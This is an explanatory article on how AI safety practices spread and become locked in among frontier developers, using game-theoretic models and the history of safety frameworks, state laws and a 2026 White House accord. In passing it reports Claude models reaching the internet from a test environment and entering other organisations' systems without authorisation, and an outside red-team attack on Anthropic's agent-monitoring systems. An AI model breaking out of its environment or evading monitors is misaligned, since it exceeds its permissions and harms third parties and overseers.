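# Self-reinforcing adoption of safety practices among AI developers

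## What does it mean for a safety practice to be locked in?

A safety practice is locked in when a developer would lose more by abandoning it than by keeping it. A safety practice is something a developer does repeatedly to reduce harm from its models, such as testing them for dangerous abilities before release. Practices can become locked in if self-reinforcing adoption goes far enough, with each developer that takes up a practice making it easier or more rewarding for the next to do the same. This matters to AI governance because most of the industry's safety practices began as voluntary ones, and a company can usually drop a practice it adopted voluntarily.

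### Frontier developers and what they do

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the companies sometimes called "frontier labs". The State of California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It defines a large frontier developer as one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the law's heavier duties apply to these large developers.

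Six practices come up often. In dangerous-capability testing, a developer measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes how Anthropic ran trials of how much its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons, and tested whether it could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety work. A misuse filter operates after release, for instance by blocking a request for instructions on growing a dangerous virus. A third practice is protecting model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A thief who copies the weights has in effect copied the model, so a developer might let only a handful of employees move the files.

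The other three practices let outsiders see some of what happens inside the company. In a published risk report, such as Anthropic's 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, a developer describes the harm its models might cause and how it assessed the danger. In an outside audit, someone the developer does not employ does the checking. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Incident disclosure means telling the public or the authorities when something has gone wrong. For example, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

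Many developers set out such practices in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards it applies. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by December 2025.

### How adoption can feed on itself

Adoption is self-reinforcing when each adopter raises the net benefit of adopting for the rest. One reason is cost. If one developer pays biologists to write a test of whether a model helps with weapons and then publishes it, the next developer pays only to run it. Another reason is the network effect, in which each user of a practice gains more from it as the number of other users grows. A common format for incident reports is of little use to a company that files alone, but if ten companies file, each can learn from the failures of the other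 nine.

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of how such gains produce lock-in. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) restates the return to a technology in this model as *a* + *rn*, where *a* is what the technology is worth to a lone adopter, *n* is the number of adopters and *r* is the gain that each of them adds. A technology with a low *a* and an early lead in *n* can therefore stay ahead of a better one that started late. A safety practice may even have a negative *a*, so that any company adopting it alone loses by it, and still be worth adopting for everyone once *n* is large enough. The tipping point is the number of adopters beyond which the remaining developers gain by adopting too.

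A safety practice is locked in when abandoning it would leave a developer worse off than keeping it, even after the original reason for it or its original sponsor is gone. A locked-in practice isn't necessarily a good one.

### Announced, carried out, widespread, locked in

News about AI safety tends to treat four different states of a safety practice as one. A practice is announced when a company says it will follow it. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which is part of SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month. The pledges stayed voluntary, and nobody set a deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House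 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Audits under the accord count only as announced until the auditors start work.

Companies can take a long time to carry out the safety practices they announce. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

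A practice is carried out when the company does it. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) committed the company to using embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic says it had begun working with them by November. Adoption on paper, in which a company takes on the name or document of a practice without the conduct that reduces risk, is often mistaken for carrying it out. California's legislators seem to have had this difference in mind, since they require a large frontier developer to implement and comply with its framework as well as write and publish it, and separately forbid false statements about compliance.

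*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. One of its cases is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Boeing's own employees, acting as representatives of the US aviation regulator, did much of the safety analysis that the regulator nominally oversaw, and the regulator's managers overruled engineers who objected. The paper draws its three cases from well-documented failures, so they show how drift happens but not how often. They do suggest a stricter reading of "carried out", under which a test is close to being adoption on paper if none of its possible results could delay a release, however diligently the staff run it.

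"Widespread" describes the industry as a whole. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes adoption, the decision of one person or firm to use a technology, from diffusion, the social process by which the level of adoption rises. How widespread a safety practice is depends a good deal on how one describes it. By December 2025, publishing a safety framework had spread further than several of the measures a reader might expect a framework to contain. All twelve frameworks that METR compared that month contained some safeguards on deployment, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Only eight set conditions for halting a model's development, and seven addressed whether tests draw out a model's full abilities.

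Whether a practice is locked in also depends on which developers one counts. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which make up a large part of the frontier but a small part of the industry, took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

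Lock-in is the hardest of the four to observe. A practice that every company follows today may depend on a single law or enthusiastic sponsor, and while that support lasts, the practice looks the same as one that would survive without it.

### A test

One way to tell whether a safety practice is locked in is to ask whether it would last if it lost a source of support, for example if its first sponsor left, legislators repealed the law behind it, or a rival developer dropped it.

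For safety frameworks the sponsor is Anthropic. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months of its scaling policy. Even if his timing is off, this is evidence that the practice spread, but it is little evidence of what the followers would do if Anthropic withdrew its policy. Anthropic has not withdrawn the policy, but it has rewritten it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, five of them from 2026. A policy can keep its title while most of its original commitments change, so the test has to track what the company does.

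Repeal has a partial precedent. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) recounted. Seventeen months later, in June 2026, Trump signed an order giving the government a look at powerful models before release, now on a voluntary basis. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, the review period was 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The legal duty did not sustain itself. The practice may have, depending on how much companies kept sharing between the two orders. But companies that kept sharing might have done so for other reasons, such as another government's rules, in which case the practice would have survived the repeal without being locked in.

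The question about a rival is probably the most demanding. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a laboratory that alone accepts tougher checks on its safety claims. It bears the burden of disclosure, documentation and hostile replication, while competitors that have not adopted the checks give nothing in return. If the benefit of a practice depends on others following it, each laboratory that drops it makes the next more likely to do the same, and the feedback that once increased adoption now reduces it.

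Whether a practice is locked in may also depend on what would replace it. *Indirect tipping (2026)* studied conventions among simulated populations of AI agents and found that the critical mass needed to overturn a convention varied with the alternative. Passing through intermediate conventions sometimes produced a change that a direct challenge never could. This is only suggestive, since companies are not simulated agents, but a developer that would never abolish its outside audit might agree to a narrower one, and then to one by a friendlier auditor.

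### Compulsion and self-sustaining practice

Suppose an annual audit costs a developer $10 million, and dropping it would cost $25 million a year, with $20 million in fines and $5 million in lost contracts. The developer keeps the audit while the law is in force, but if the law is repealed, dropping the audit costs only $5 million, so the developer drops it. If the fines were instead $10 million and the lost contracts $15 million, the developer would behave the same way while the law was in force, but it would keep the audit after repeal. When only the law compels a practice, the whole penalty for dropping it is legal and lasts only as long as somebody enforces the law. In a self-sustaining process, the penalty comes from customers, staff, insurers and other developers, who have their own reasons to keep imposing it.

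A legal requirement can still start self-reinforcing adoption. To comply, companies hire specialists and settle on formats, auditors train people to meet the demand, and customers get used to reading the results. Much of that remains if the law is repealed. Requirements to publish may be especially useful because they let customers and employees see and react when a company weakens its policy. California, for example, requires a large frontier developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

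Voluntary practice also influences law. In the findings of Senate Bill 53, the legislature noted that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, and cited their uneven reporting as a reason to make reporting mandatory. The law also requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so a practice that spreads voluntarily can gain some legal weight without a new statute. The text of the White House accord also allows that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

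### Four channels, and competition

A safety practice could spread from one developer to the rest through imitation and shared tools, insurance, procurement, and hiring. A developer can copy what a rival has shown to be workable and reuse the rival's published tests and safeguards. An insurer that prices risk and sets conditions for cover could reduce harm much as a regulator would, an idea known as regulation by insurance. A large buyer can impose a procurement condition, a requirement that a supplier must meet to sell to it. Engineers who prefer to work where a practice is in force give other employers a reason to adopt it.

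In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) treats published techniques, recruits, customers and the media as parts of a "race to the top", in which competition pushes rivals to strengthen their safety practices. He calls these effects very strong, though he runs the company whose strategy depends on them. He also acknowledges that the race to the bottom, in which competition weakens those practices, is "very real".

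Competition can undo all four channels because safety work takes time now and most of its benefit comes later. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds this mismatch in the frontier AI industry, where firms compete fiercely for market share. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed that July, says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), however, even a purely selfish firm has some reason for restraint because a disaster would end both firms' profits.

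A further difficulty, which Amodei concedes, is that a company does more to raise other companies' safety standards when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a poor tradeoff because rivals then copy the leader's pace along with its safety practices, and he regards even Anthropic's practices as "woefully inadequate".

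## When does adoption by some developers lead the rest to follow?

Whether a developer gains by following its rivals into a safety practice depends partly on how many of them already follow it, and a simple formula shows how. Suppose there are *N* developers, and one of them is deciding whether to adopt a practice that *k* of the others already follow. Its net gain from adopting is

*G*(*k*) = *b* + *rk* − *c* − *d*(*N* − 1 − *k*)

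The private benefit, *b*, is what even a lone adopter would get, for example from fewer accidents. Each fellow adopter adds *r*, perhaps by publishing tests that the others can reuse. The practice costs *c*, and an adopter loses *d* to each of the *N* − 1 − *k* holdouts, the rivals that have not adopted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that may lose market share to less cautious rivals if it delays a release for more testing.

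### An example with six developers

Let *N* = 6, *b* = 1, *r* = 1, *c* = 4 and *d* = 0.5, in millions of dollars a year. These numbers are illustrative. A developer that adopts alone gains 1, pays 4 and loses 0.5 to each of five rivals, so it ends up 5.5 worse off. Each additional adopter improves this result by 1.5, because it adds 1 in shared benefits and ends the loss of 0.5 to that rival. The table shows the net gain from adopting in this case and in three variations.

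| Other developers that have adopted (*k*) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −5.5 | −4 | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| With an insurance discount of 1.5 | −4 | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| With the discount and a procurement reward of 1.5 | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Fiercer competition (*d* = 1.5), no rewards | −10.5 | −8 | −5.5 | −3 | −0.5 | 2 |

In the starting case, a developer benefits from adopting once four others have, so the tipping point is 4. If all six developers have adopted, each is 2 better off than it would be if it left, so none wants to leave. If none has adopted, none wants to start. The same six developers with the same payoffs can therefore settle in either state, and an outsider who saw only one could easily take it for the only possible one.

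Universal adoption in this example survives one defector. If a new chief executive takes one company out, the other five still have four fellow adopters each and gain 0.5 by staying. The company that left would also gain by coming back. But if two companies leave and stay out, the remaining four have only three fellow adopters each and lose 1 a year by continuing, so they leave as well. The outcome depends on who moves first, because either defector would gain by returning while the other four were still in.

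Fiercer competition makes universal adoption more fragile without any visible change, so full participation is weak evidence that a practice is secure. When *d* rises to 1.5, a developer whose five rivals have all adopted still gains 2, because there are no holdouts to lose business to. But if one developer defects, the payoff for each of the remaining five now falls to −0.5, and adoption collapses.

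### Who moves first

Since the six developers are identical, none of them will start unless something outside the model pushes it. Real developers differ, and small differences can decide the outcome. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows this with an imaginary riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does, the point at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. In the example, 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the crowd would be almost the same, but only one person would riot.

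If six developers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for adopting a safety practice, where a threshold is the number of others that must adopt first, all six will adopt. If the company with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first would adopt. Observers might conclude that the first industry cares about safety and the second doesn't, but Granovetter warns against this inference. Anthropic published its scaling policy when nobody else had one, so its threshold for that practice was zero. How far such an example spreads depends on whether another developer is close to adopting the practice too. Winning over a company that is close to adopting may therefore be more useful than spending the same effort on the most reluctant one.

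Companies also have to guess what their rivals will do. In 1985 the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner found that an industry would not stay stuck with an old standard when a better one was available if all firms had the same preferences and full information. When firms were unsure of one another's preferences, however, each might wait for another to go first, even if all of them would have been glad to switch together, a problem the economists called "excess inertia". In the six-developer example, a company gains 2 by adopting if the other five also adopt, but loses 5.5 if it adopts alone. A joint announcement could lead such companies to adopt if they believed one another.

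Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, found that buyers' expectations play a similar role. Before buying, people in their model of products with network effects must guess how many users each firm's network will have. If they expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. Several outcomes are therefore possible, each confirming the expectations that produced it. When all products are compatible, the model has only one outcome, since buyers no longer need to guess whose network will win.

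Compatibility matters for safety practices too. If every developer runs its own tests and reports them in its own format, companies can make little use of each other's results, and *r* may be close to zero however many companies test. Railways have the same problem with track gauge. As the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* notes, a gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting lines use it. But the companies best placed to set a common standard may not want one. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would raise overall welfare, while small firms tend to favour it. By analogy, a developer already known for careful testing might prefer a proprietary method to a shared one that lets smaller rivals prove they are just as careful.

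### Rewards that shift the payoff and rewards that grow

An insurance discount of 1.5 for each adopter raises the net gain by 1.5 at every level of adoption and lowers the tipping point from 4 to 3. If a large customer adds a procurement reward of the same size for each adopter, the tipping point falls to 2. Universal adoption also becomes more stable, surviving two defectors with the discount and three with both rewards. In the formula, these rewards have the same effect as a larger *b* or a smaller *c*.

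*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes several incentives for better safety research, most of which do not require a laboratory to wait for its rivals. For example, conferences could refuse papers that make high-stakes safety claims unless they include replication materials and reports of adversarial testing. Funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets to pay outsiders to try to refute prominent claims, which would spare each laboratory the cost of checking its competitors' work. Governments could write research standards into procurement rules, so that companies would recover the cost of compliance through sales.

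Other rewards grow with adoption. Suppose an insurer learns more about losses as more developers report them, and passes on the savings as a discount of 0.5 for each fellow adopter. This also lowers the tipping point to 3, but a lone adopter loses 5.5, compared with 4 under the fixed discount. Once all six have adopted, each is 4.5 better off than it would be outside, compared with 3.5 under the fixed discount. A sponsor could therefore use the fixed discount to get adoption started, then switch to the growing one to sustain it.

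Reducing the competitive loss, *d*, by contrast, helps most when there are many holdouts and has no effect when there are none. Even with *d* at zero, a lone adopter in the example would lose 3 a year, because the practice costs 4 and brings it only 1. Competition therefore only partly explains why nobody wants to go first.

### Can the industry settle on a worse practice?

Developers may also have to choose between two practices, such as rival methods of testing a model, rather than decide whether to adopt one. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modeled this kind of choice between technologies. He found that chance events could decide which technology won, even if it was the worse one, and that the winner would be hard to dislodge with ordinary taxes or subsidies.

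*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier working paper, makes the mechanism easier to follow. Buyers from two equally large groups arrive in random order. One group prefers technology A and the other prefers B. Suppose the first group values A at 10 more than B, and each past adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. If a chance run of buyers who prefer B pushes its lead past 10 adopters, even the buyers who prefer A will choose B. From then on, every buyer picks B and its lead keeps growing. A subsidy that would have tipped the balance early on is now too small. Arthur compares this to drivers on an island who are free to use either side of the road. Once enough of them drive on the left, paying a few to drive on the right won't make the rest switch.

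Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that harmful lock-in is much rarer than this suggests. Many early choices persist and do no harm, and others turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen. They count a market as having failed only if people passed up a better option that was known and worth the cost of obtaining. They apply this test to a table of payoffs from Arthur's article, in which the first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B, although B becomes better for everyone if more than thirty people adopt it. Arthur expects the first adopter to choose A and the rest to follow. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that people who know the table and expect more than thirty adopters will all choose B, and that if nobody knows the table, nobody has made an avoidable mistake.

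They add that someone who does know can often profit by correcting the error. If payoffs like these belonged to two towns competing for 100 firms, the owner of all the land in the worse town could profitably spend up to 1,450 to attract early arrivals, while the owner of the better town could spend up to 2,090, so the better town should win. They also dispute a favourite example of harmful lock-in, the victory of the VHS video format over Betamax. VHS used a larger cassette that held more tape, and buyers preferred its longer recording time.

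The economic historian Paul David answered these critics, who had also attacked his account of the QWERTY keyboard, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (David, 2000). He defines lock-in as entry into a stable state, good or bad, that a system cannot leave without an outside shock. His critics recognise harmful lock-in only where everyone would still gain from leaving after paying all the costs of organising the move. David objects that rational people would rarely stay in such a situation, so this definition makes harmful lock-in rare. The costs of organising a move may be high, he argues, and they are a real loss if a better choice at the start would have avoided them. He also faults his critics for ignoring government remedies.

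Both arguments partly apply to AI safety practices. The landowner's solution requires an owner, and usually nobody owns a safety practice. A company that publishes a test for others to use can't subsidise the first adopters and recover the money from later ones. An insurer or a large customer might play part of the landowner's role if it expected to gain from wide adoption. But the coordination costs that David emphasises are probably lower among half a dozen frontier developers than among millions of people buying video recorders.

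### Coordination problem or prisoner's dilemma

The starting case in the six-developer example is a coordination problem, because universal adoption and universal refusal are both stable. In a prisoner's dilemma, only universal refusal is stable, because each developer does better by refusing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone adopted.

Raising the cost of the practice from 4 to 7 can turn a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma. Adopting then leaves a developer at least 1 worse off than refusing, however many of its five rivals have adopted. Suppose each adopter also makes an industry-wide disaster less likely, and that this is worth 1 to every other developer. This benefit doesn't appear in *G*(*k*), because a developer gets it whether or not it adopts. If all six adopt, each gains 5 from the others' adoption and loses 1 from its own, for a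 total of 4, compared with 0 if nobody adopts. But a developer that drops out while the other five continue gets 5, so each has a reason to drop out, and they all end up with 0.

In the coordination problem, a sponsor could pay developers to adopt until five had done so and then stop, because the practice would by then sustain itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, adoption would collapse as soon as the payments ended. Announcements and mutual reassurance would not help either, since each developer gains by defecting even when it is sure the others will cooperate. A permanent reward of 1.5 would make universal adoption stable again, though a single defector would undo it.

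*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that competition in AI is plausibly a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that accelerates may capture the entire market if its rivals hold back, and one that holds back may become obsolete if they accelerate, so accelerating is the better choice either way. This argument is strong only if the winner gains a large advantage over the loser. In a model of two competing countries in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a player that wins safely gets 1 and one that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* is close to zero, the loser does nearly as well as the winner, and racing adds danger for almost no reward. The size of *W* is a question about AI markets and military power that game theory can't settle.

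### Models of AI races

The best-known formal model of an AI race is by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). *Cooperating against Catastrophe* summarizes it as a model in which each developer makes a single, final decision, and the desire to finish first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. The model helps explain why a cautious developer loses ground to competitors, but it can't show one developer following another because no developer can respond to what a rival has done.

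*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. The paper's own model separates three reasons for a firm to race: it discounts the future, others bear some of the danger it creates, and it is competing for a prize. Only the third corresponds closely to *d* in the six-developer example, so lowering *d* would leave the other two in place.

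*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can change their development speed at any time. Safety knowledge grows steadily and independently of the firms, but more slowly than a firm can develop its models at full speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster. If that risk is low, racing is stable and lasting restraint by both firms is not. If it is high, the opposite holds. In between, both outcomes are stable, and the firms face a coordination problem. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety knowledge grows faster or the firms are more patient, but faster safety progress alone cannot rule out racing. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides new capabilities until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

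Another group of models uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) starts from a model in which two developers race for a prize. Safe development costs more and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe development is faster, at speed *s*, but with probability *p*ᵣ the unsafe developer suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. The prize is large compared with what developers earn along the way.

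The model has three zones. When the disaster risk *p*ᵣ is below 1 − 1/*s*, developers as a group do better by being unsafe, and unsafe development spreads. When it is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), the group does better by being safe, and safety spreads. Between these values is the "dilemma zone", where the group would do better if everyone were safe, but imitation spreads unsafe development. With *s* = 1.5, the speed used in the paper's plots, the dilemma zone runs from a disaster risk of about 33% to about 78%.

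The payoffs imply that this zone has two parts. Two safe developers share the prize equally. If one switches to unsafe development and avoids disaster, it gets the whole prize, and gets it sooner. At *s* = 1.5, switching gives a higher expected payoff as long as the risk of disaster is below about 67%. From 33% to 67%, the developers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. From 67% to 78%, they have a coordination problem. A safe developer facing another safe one has no reason to switch, but imitation still tends to lead the population to unsafe development. Reassuring developers about one another's intentions could therefore work only when the risk is above 67%.

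The model includes only developers' own gains and losses, so these percentages shouldn't be used as policy thresholds. A 30% chance of disaster can be acceptable "for the group" in the model because the group includes only developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. If the model included those harms, safe development would become the better choice for society at much lower levels of risk.

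People don't always respond to risk as such models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game to study language models, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Unsafe choices also raised a player's chance of losing everything at the end. The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's hypothesis that behaviour would differ between levels of risk. Participants' choices depended instead on how they had begun, what their opponents did and the fear of falling behind. Volunteers in a game don't represent companies well, but the result suggests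 that warning developers about danger may do less to encourage safe development than reducing what they lose by falling behind.

### Pledges and inspectors

Han and colleagues then let developers make a mutual pledge. Before the race, each could offer to develop safely, and the pledge took effect only if both agreed. If a developer broke its pledge, its partner or an outside institution could punish it by slowing it down. A developer that refused to pledge could take risks without punishment. In the dilemma zone, pledges backed by sanctions produced considerably more safe behaviour than punishment alone. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this line of research, contrasts these pledges with sanctions on all unsafe development, which reduced welfare in some low-risk races by discouraging useful innovation.

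The pledge works partly because it is conditional. Under several of the model's strategies, a developer acts safely only when its partner has also committed, so it avoids the loss a lone adopter would face. The sanction then penalizes developers that pledge and cheat. Both parts depend on developers being able to tell whether a partner is keeping its word, which they can do in the model. It may be much harder to check whether a real company has tested its models as thoroughly as it promised.

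In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) examined regulatory markets for AI. In such a market, the government sets safety targets and requires AI companies to hire licensed private regulators, which compete for their business, to do the checking. A good regulator pays more for staff and tools and catches unsafe companies more often. At intermediate levels of risk, both safe and unsafe development can be stable, and a high enough detection rate can move all the companies from unsafe to safe development.

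How the government pays the regulators turned out to be critical. Paying them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch undermines good regulators. Companies behave safely when they see that a regulator is good, so it earns no bounties to cover its higher costs. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. This requires a government capable of checking the regulators' work.

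The evolutionary models simulate populations of 50 or 100 companies that gradually copy successful behaviour. There are only a few frontier developers, so there is far less room for gradual imitation, and one company's decision can move the industry past a tipping point in either direction.

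## How did frontier safety frameworks spread from one company to an industry?

Safety frameworks are the best-documented case of a safety practice spreading among AI developers. One company had a framework in September 2023, and twelve had one by March 2025. Their dates and contents give some evidence of why companies adopted them and whether each adoption made the next more attractive.

### From one policy to twelve

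The US government asked AI companies for safety promises before any of them had a framework. In July 2023 President Biden announced the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, made by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined on September 12, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

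Later that month, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described a more conditional promise. In an RSP, a developer specifies how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop deploying or scaling up models until those protections improved. METR, then called ARC Evals, hoped that adopting an RSP would be "a strong and reliable signal" that a company would notice when further scaling had become too dangerous.

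Anthropic published its own RSP the same month. The policy required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model could, for example, help someone create biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels and described levels 2 and 3 in detail, but left level 4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

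OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, the companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish their own frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Meta published its framework about a week before the Paris summit, 17 months after Anthropic's. The forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* predicted that several more would appear within days, as companies tried to look as if they were keeping their Seoul promises.

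METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three companies. METR counted twelve in March 2025 and the same number in December 2025. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, and they made up 60% of the companies that had promised a framework. Of the other eight signatories, six had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR listed no frameworks from companies that hadn't signed.

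The twelve frameworks also differ in substance. In METR's comparison, nine set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add protection. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had none, although these were central to the original idea. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, while Google DeepMind's extends to models that manipulate people or pursue goals their developers didn't intend. All twelve companies published a framework, but only some adopted the conditional promise that METR had proposed.

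### From company policy to law

Legislators then began to require what the companies had been doing voluntarily. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess their models' risks and take measures to reduce them.

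The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, places broad duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the 2025 Code of Practice gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign must define risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Act's heaviest duties begin at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December. RAISE ended up with the same computing power and revenue thresholds as SB 53.

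Most of the stronger proposals failed. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. After fierce opposition, New York's legislators removed a similar requirement from RAISE, along with a ban on deploying models that posed too much risk. Illinois kept mandatory outside evaluation in its law, SB 315. The EU code also requires it, but exempts models similar to one already considered safe and developers that can't find qualified evaluators.

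CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on other legislatures. Once California had settled on a modest disclosure law, New York and Massachusetts quickly moved their own bills towards it. A draft federal bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, uses the same core requirements and would block state laws on AI development for three years. This copying makes frameworks harder for companies to abandon, but only because the law requires them.

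### The White House Accord

California and New York had declined to require outside audits, but companies promised them voluntarily in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. The accord began with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which had been slow to publish a framework. According to Stan, the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped win the other executives' support.

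Under the accord, companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, paying attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. They also try to prevent models from entering computer systems in unintended ways. The internal team, external auditor and board committee are meant to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Mascellino also reported an agreement to meet regularly to set common standards.

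The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the White House announced five, which Stan set out in a table. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. The wording published in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* is "minimum internal standards", which seems to let each company write its own.

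Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, though both have published frameworks, so a company that adopts one safety practice won't necessarily adopt the next. No European or Chinese developer signed it. The accord carries no penalties, and the auditors still have no deadline. Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

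The accord could still change what some signatories do. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. If xAI has a working one in early 2027, that would suggest the accord changed the company's practices.

### Anthropic's theory of change

Anthropic hoped from the start that other companies would copy its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). When it released the third version in February 2026, it described four ways the RSP was supposed to reduce risk and assessed how each had gone.

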